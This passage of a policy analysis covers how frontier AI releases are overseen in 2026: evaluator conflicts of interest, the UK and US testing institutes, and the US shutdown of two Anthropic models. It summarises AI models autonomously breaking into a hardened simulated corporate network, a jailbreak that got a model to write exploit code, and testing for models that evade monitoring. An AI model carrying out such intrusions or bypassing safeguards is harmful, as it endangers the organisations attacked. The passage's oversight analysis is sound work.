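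Personal ties can also affect judgment. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditing rules would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. The field is small enough that stricter rules would exclude many of the people who understand the models best, but disclosure alone does not remove the conflict.

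The more familiar problem with the Accenture partnership is that Anthropic is paying for its own examination. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, but the managers in charge of the contract may still want to keep it, and Accenture also helps customers adopt AI.

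Confidentiality terms make a lenient evaluator harder to spot. Companies have good reasons to impose them, and evaluators need to keep secrets to get access. METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames for the models (METR, 2026). Even their colleagues at METR may therefore be unable to check a judgment before publication.

A company that can choose its evaluator can hire the organisation with the least demanding methods, or not renew the contract of one that found too many problems. At Anthropic, the Trust approves reviewers, which limits this somewhat. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled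 on the one that regulates the accountants of US public companies, that could withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) favours publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If evaluators have to show their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which of them are competent, and companies will gain less from hiring a friendly one. Cotra also doubts that auditing is the right model yet, because companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. The redactions in METR's November assessment show how hard it is to publish the evidence while a company controls what evaluators may release.

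A more thorough remedy would be for an independent body, rather than the company, to choose the evaluator. That body could rate evaluators on the quality of their work, assign them to developers and pay them from a common fund, much as researchers did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. An evaluator's next job would then no longer depend on pleasing the last company it examined.

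Rating the evaluators would be the hard part. A company's collapse may expose a financial auditor's failures, but waiting for an AI catastrophe to expose a careless evaluator would be too dangerous. The rating body could instead test evaluators by giving them a model with a hidden flaw or a risk report with deliberate errors. Assigning evaluators also requires enough qualified ones, and there are not many.

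### How much work evaluators can do

No accreditation scheme exists, so nobody can say exactly how many organisations are qualified. Anthropic has named three it is working with, and Apollo Research wants to do similar work. Their skills only partly overlap. METR specialises in assessing what AI agents can do and whether companies can control them. It did not review the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February report, and it said it lacked the expertise to judge whether automated research would become dangerous earlier in those fields than in AI.

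METR's review of the sabotage report took three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March. The review of the survey took more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April, and covered only one section of one report. METR published its verdict on the models of 15 July on 5 November, about sixteen weeks later. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model, so a three-week review begun on the day of the warning would have left less than a week to act on the result.

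Embedding should save some of this time, since evaluators who already know the systems do not have to start with a list of questions. But it takes a lot of staff time. The autumn assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. Even then, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

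If five companies each needed an assessment of that size twice a year in four areas of risk, the work would take about 1,100 person-weeks a year, or around 24 people working full time. METR lists 27 technical staff, excluding its leadership, and they also do research and build tests. The industry would therefore need a workforce of about METR's size for these assessments alone, with many more specialists in biology and cybersecurity. Employing them would cost little compared with what the companies spend on computing. The investment that Anthropic and Accenture have planned could pay for far more people, but they would be working under a contract with Anthropic.

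## Government testing institutes that advise but cannot block

A government can test AI models without taking fees from the companies that build them, and it can draw on classified information about weapons and hackers that private evaluators usually lack. The two most important testing institutes for frontier models are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

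AISI is a directorate of the UK's science department. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. NIST now calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still uses the old abbreviation for some of the centre's work. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that an executive order imposed the term "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, which is probably why the name changed.

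### Access by agreement

Neither institute can veto a release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot even compel a company to share a model, and that only new legislation could change that. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, and the functions NIST lists for it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* do not include the power to block a release.

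Other parts of the US government have more influence. In July 2026 CNBC reported that the Trump administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models, although a White House official said the administration did not approve releases (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

CAISI has agreements with five companies. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. HPCwire's *Commerce's CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Testing Pacts* reports that these three will supply some versions of their models with safeguards removed.

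Testing time is short. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the US government access up to 30 days before release, but does not require it. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI ran its cyber tests of OpenAI's model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its own safety findings on the model four days later.

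CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in systems from US adversaries. AISI's work is broader and includes testing whether models can evade monitoring and how well they persuade people.

AISI publishes some of its findings, and its directors can write directly to the head of government, as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) did in November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. CAISI works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. It has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

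The institutes can test such open-weight models without anyone's permission. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Outsiders can use these measurements to check a company's claims about marginal risk, because they show what attackers can already get elsewhere. But they may not predict the next gap, since AISI cautions that open models might not repeat the most recent jumps in closed models' abilities.

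### The Zero Energy tests

AISI's best-known result of 2026 came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built to be hard to break into. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier simulation, of a small, weakly defended network with a planted way in. Zero Energy had no planted way in, so a model had to find its own.

The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate work, management and research. Protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that detected attacks on individual machines, and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

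Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems. AISI instructed it to take control of the research machines by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password, and gave it no further help.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
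| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have under a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

The models also behaved in ways AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. To succeed, they formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

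Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, states that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network or responding to intrusions. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

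A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. AISI considers this equivalent to starting with a foothold inside the company. It plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version, which should show how much the misconfiguration helped.

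The models also had no internet access, which may have held them back, and better supporting tools, a larger budget or a human partner might have improved their results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI therefore treats the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

### Support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the Zero Energy network through routes its designers had not intended. This result bears on one of OpenAI's two criteria for a Critical rating in cybersecurity, whether a model can carry out a new attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

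OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra Critical in September and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating when it launched that model in November. On 1 December, AISI published test results that it said supported both ratings, but OpenAI, not AISI, had decided them. OpenAI may have seen some of the results earlier, but the public could not use them to question either release beforehand.

People can also disagree about how the threshold's wording applies to the test results. Somebody has to decide whether a network with a misconfigured router and a missing protection counts as "hardened", and whether recovering one administrator's password is a high-level goal. The private evaluator Irregular examined GPT-6 Astra separately and found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy was less than fully hardened, but a company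 wanting to avoid a Critical rating could have relied on Irregular's finding and dismissed AISI's.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also measures how well the model evades detection, which Zero Energy could not measure. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though it had improved at finding and exploiting flaws. An attacker who can break in but not stay hidden is less dangerous to a well-monitored company, but many companies do not have a security team watching around the clock.

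AISI ran its cyber tests with OpenAI's safeguards disabled, so the tests provide no evidence on whether those safeguards suffice. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber requests, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were enough.

### How the institutes compare with private evaluators

AISI has far more money than CAISI and far more technical staff than METR. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post from Granted AI, a company that helps people find grants, puts CAISI's operating budget for the 2026 fiscal year at $10 million, the same as in the previous two years.

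| Body | Funding | Technical staff | Dependence on the companies it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million a year from the UK government | More than 100 | Needs their consent for early access |
| CAISI | $10 million a year from the US government | NIST gives no figure | Needs their consent for early access |
| METR | Mainly donations | 27, excluding leadership | Needs their consent and accepts free model use |
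| Accenture | Its own investment and Anthropic's, at least $1 billion each over five years | Still recruiting and training | Anthropic pays it |

The budget of the US institute, CAISI, has stayed stable even though its workload is growing. It went from two partner companies to five in May, and the models it has to test have become much more capable. Some bills in Congress would give it a larger role, which it could not perform well without more people.

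Pay is a weakness for AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. A public mission and early access to unreleased models evidently attract good people, but an AI company can offer them much more money after a few years. Losing a handful of specialists would hurt the institute because it has to finish its tests within days.

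Governments have a clearer advantage in classified knowledge. A private evaluator can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is scientifically correct, but may not know whether hostile groups are struggling with the step it describes. Intelligence agencies sometimes know this. AISI has staff from the national security community, and the National Cyber Security Centre advised it on Zero Energy.

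CAISI's role in classified testing is less clear. NIST assigns it to lead unclassified evaluations, while Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026) reports that the May agreements provide for testing in classified environments. CAISI could do both by handing the classified parts to other agencies. However, outsiders cannot check a warning that rests on classified evidence.

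Neither institute depends on company fees, so neither risks losing a client by reporting bad news. They are still not fully independent. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, once led OpenAI's governance team. Excluding people with that experience would weaken the institute, because they know how the companies work, but an institute whose staff may judge former colleagues should disclose those ties prominently.

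### Advice that companies can ignore and access they can lose

Critics of a purely advisory institute point out that a company can release a model whatever the institute finds. In a mild example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September before AISI had finished testing whether the model might evade monitoring. There is no public record of AISI advising against a release that then went ahead, but it may give such advice in private.

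Testing institutes can easily lose access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the justification as "Because they're American companies".

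Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos 5.1 as a result. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. The White House reversed its request after 17 days, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the *Telegraph*. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the reversal followed lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

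The gap was short, but if it had lasted until mid-November, AISI could not have tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. A UK law requiring companies to share models would only partly help, because a US company facing conflicting demands might obey the US government and delay its British launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access and help set requirements for private testing firms, which the UK's accreditation service could then certify. Certifying firms would ease the shortage of qualified evaluators, but the firms would also need access to the models.

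Defenders of the advisory role reply that a veto would make companies less candid. An engineer who tells an adviser about a worrying result may get help with it, but telling a regulator could stop the launch. Some evidence fits this argument. Companies have voluntarily given both institutes versions of their models without safeguards, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

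But nobody can compare this with how companies would treat the same institutes if they had a veto, because neither institute has ever had one. Candour was also easy in the Zero Energy tests, since OpenAI had already declared GPT-6 Astra Critical and had little to lose from a second opinion that agreed. A better test would be whether a company shares evidence that contradicts its own claim that a model is safe. A regulator with a legal right to see test records would depend less on companies' candour.

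The same defenders expect an adviser to face less political pressure than a body whose refusal could cost a company billions of dollars. The events of 2026 count against this. The White House interrupted AISI's work even though AISI had no veto. CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI's official duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it both tests US companies' models and defends those companies' interests abroad.

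AISI is also close to ministers. In September, a single appointment made Leung both its vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, as announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's warnings can therefore reach ministers quickly, but someone who helps run it also advises politicians who may want a model released for economic reasons. Giving the institute a veto would probably increase political pressure on it, but a fixed term of office and a duty to publish findings would protect an adviser as much as a regulator.

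## The US government's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

CAISI cannot block a release, but its parent, the US Commerce Department, forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. Anthropic had judged the safeguards on one of them, Claude Fable 5, good enough for public use. Three days after the launch, the department overrode that judgment with export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

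### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, would decide which models had crossed it. This decision would cover only half of a threshold determination, because the director would judge what a model can do but not whether its safeguards suffice.

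The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for early access. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and help officials choose those partners. Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

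The disclaimer addressed the fear that voluntary review could become licensing. That fear had helped to stop an earlier draft. Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after calls from technology leaders including David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. The version Trump signed also cut the access period from 90 days. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the section that rules out licensing also creates the government benchmark a licensing system would need.

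### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the agencies' deadline, so the company had no finished framework to follow. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners for defensive security work.

Before the launch, Anthropic had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, with help from the US government, AISI and private testers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrower ones.

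Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon did. Their method got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy told Bessent that other companies' models were a concern too.

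Officials spent much of the next day on calls with Anthropic. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not comply, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, as News Times (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg.

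The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

### The two accounts

| Point in dispute | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | It revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |
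| Had the government accepted the release? | Anthropic failed to honour the executive order | Officials knew of the launch in advance and approved it |
| Did Anthropic have a chance to respond? | Officials asked for hours, and the company refused to act | The demand came without details, and the company did not refuse to resolve the issue |

Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A senior official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Digital Today, citing *Politico*, reports that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration considered the evidence sufficient.

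Anthropic has published much more to support its side. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

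This argument about marginal risk is good but limited. It shows that Amazon's researchers got little from Fable that they could not have got elsewhere. It does not rule out that a more persistent attacker could extend the method to abilities only Fable had. Officials may have worried about that, but they have published no evidence for it.

The bypass also cannot explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was never on general sale. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials had a second motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Weeks earlier, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.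 Anthropic says it cut off a telecommunications company promptly when asked. According to a *Washington Post* report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

Officials were therefore probably deciding both whether Fable's safeguards worked and whether they trusted Anthropic to choose who used Mythos. The government has a stronger case for intervening on the second question, because it may know things about foreign companies that Anthropic does not. The public evidence suggests that the hold on Fable was a mistake.

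### How the models returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on it, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

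Fable stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. That sequence makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's testers thought highly of safeguards the department had treated as inadequate, though they may have formed that view only after the order.

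Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to provide staff and computing power for testing, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. Some of this was not new, because Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. But the commitments went well beyond repairing one flaw, and Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's best products off the market.

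### What the government knew and what it disclosed

The finding that set off the order came from a company, even though the government had tested Fable before launch and could draw on secret intelligence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). No written evaluation is public.

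Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence, and that it had to work out which report had prompted the order. A developer in that position cannot quickly correct a mistake or fix a real problem. Even if officials needed to protect intelligence about China, they could have given Anthropic a written description of a flaw in its own product.

Officials also never specified how good the safeguards had to be. Press accounts suggested that they wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's retests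 are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. The scale could make such disputes easier to settle, but it would be used to assess the products of the companies writing it.

### Motives and old quarrels

The administration would not profit from selling Fable, so it did not have the financial conflict of interest that weakens a company's judgment of its own model. Amazon's warning is also more credible because Amazon had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic and was risking the value of that stake. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials, but it did not name them. If any were rivals of Anthropic, they had a reason to exaggerate.

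The political conflict is harder to dismiss. Earlier in the year the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk and ordering federal agencies to stop using its products. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled this unlawful in August. Lin wrote of the government's justification that "the record is slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

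White House officials insist that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the export controls. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026) quotes another official complaining, "They screwed us." A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a change in Anthropic's attitude might be enough if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak. A company's attitude matters if officials have to rely on the company to report problems, but it is a poor measure of whether a model is safe.

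None of this proves that the June order was retaliation. Within two weeks the administration had also restricted a model from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit that month. That suggests officials were worried about powerful models. Still, a court has found that the administration used national security to punish Anthropic, so people have good reason to want evidence before they accept officials' claims about Fable.

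### The legal standard

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how much danger the public should accept, though foreign users had no say in this decision either. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Two days before the order, Amodei called for mandatory testing by outside experts, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

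Lutnick instead relied on two existing powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing privately to a single company. Kessler said BIS does not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

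Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this use of the law was new. Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet, while the models stay on a server. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which implies that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it. The law firm also found no precedent for using rules about particular countries' military intelligence services to restrict every foreign person.

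Lawyers disagree about how weak the order's legal basis was. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of the technology behind it, since the user never sees the weights or the code. Rozenshtein finds the government's theory at least plausible, because some of the model's answers could themselves be controlled information, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But that would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers. On this theory, both the legality and the wisdom of the order depend on whether the safeguards worked, which is disputed.

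No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic chose to negotiate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. A company that loses its best product overnight will usually settle before a judge can rule, so the government could use this power many times without a court ruling on it.

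### Fast but blunt

The government moved faster than any outside body described so far. Lutnick's letter came only about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent. That speed would have been valuable if the danger had been real and immediate.

But the tool was a poor fit. Officials wanted to keep hacking abilities from hostile users, but a rule based on nationality also cut off American companies, allied governments and the defenders who were using Mythos to find and fix flaws. Rozenshtein points out that restricting foreign employees could also have kept some of the researchers best able to fix the problem from working on it. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, blames a lack of preparation and expert staff for what he calls an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

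The Atlantic Council's analysis proposes that any emergency order require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, sent to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The written finding would have helped Anthropic by giving it a specific claim to answer, but the expiry date would not have helped, because the controls lasted only 18 days.

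### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos, it launched the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes Altman as writing "Bad news" and explaining that the government had asked for a limited preview. The administration approved a broad launch about twelve days later.

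OpenAI complied with the request but said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). The government did not publicly use any legal power against OpenAI, and it may not have needed to, because it had just shown what could happen to a company that refused. An informal request is also harder to challenge than an export order, because the company has technically agreed to it and there may be no document for a court to review.

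### A definition the public cannot read

On 4 August, White House officials showed the completed framework to more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The officials did not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

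The definition covers only closed models. Exempting open-weight models spares smaller developers a review they might struggle to afford and helps American open models compete with Chinese ones, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours, but nobody can recall copies of an open one. The best open models have recently been only months behind closed models at hacking, so an exempt model could soon match the abilities that alarmed officials in June.

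The government has kept most other details secret. Fortune (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry do not know the thresholds, which models are covered, or who the trusted partners are. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), a coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework, and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not released the framework by 10 September.

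Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the test questions could help developers train models to pass or show attackers which abilities to look for. The government could still publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, how long a review lasts and who makes the decision. It is unclear who does make the decision. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that Bessent, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, share the work and that no single official is in charge.

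### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration's formal position is that developers take part voluntarily. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interprets the September accord between the White House and six companies as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt.

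Critics on both the left and the right doubt that companies can opt out in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already in June described the executive order as a de facto licensing system. The critics' best evidence came from Kessler, who told Congress that companies now know BIS can restrict their models if they skip the voluntary process.

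The critics are right about the government's power. After June, a US company would take a large risk by launching a leading closed model against the White House's wishes. But the system lacks much of what makes licensing useful. An ordinary licence applicant knows what it must prove, receives a decision with reasons and can appeal, and the public knows that a licensed product has passed a required test. Under the 2026 arrangements, a company can tell officials about a model, let them test it and still lose it three days after launch, as Anthropic did. Customers cannot tell whether the government examined a model, found it safe or simply decided not to object.

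Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model, or holding back one company's release while approving a release from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but the executive order would not require the White House to disclose it.

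## How enacted laws divide the decision

The export controls that the US government used against Anthropic were not designed for AI releases, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws specifically for frontier models. All four let the company decide first whether its model has crossed a threshold. Only the EU's AI Act lets a public body overrule the company and take a model off the market because of the danger it poses.

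| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the danger threshold? | Company | Company | Company | Company, under a Code of Practice; the European Commission can object |
| Who judges whether a model has crossed it? | Company | Company | Company | Company first; the Commission can run its own evaluation |
| Who judges the safeguards? | Company | Company | Company; a yearly auditor checks that it followed its framework | Company first; the Commission can demand stronger ones |
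| Who can stop the model? | Only the company | Only the company, if it has registered | Only the company, if it has registered | The Commission can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

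California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will phase in its law over 2027 and 2028. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

### Whom the state laws cover and what they count as dangerous

The best-known numbers in the state laws, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, determine which companies must comply, not whether a model is dangerous. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later rounds of training. Every developer of such a model has some duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*,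 which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, uses the same two figures, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315.

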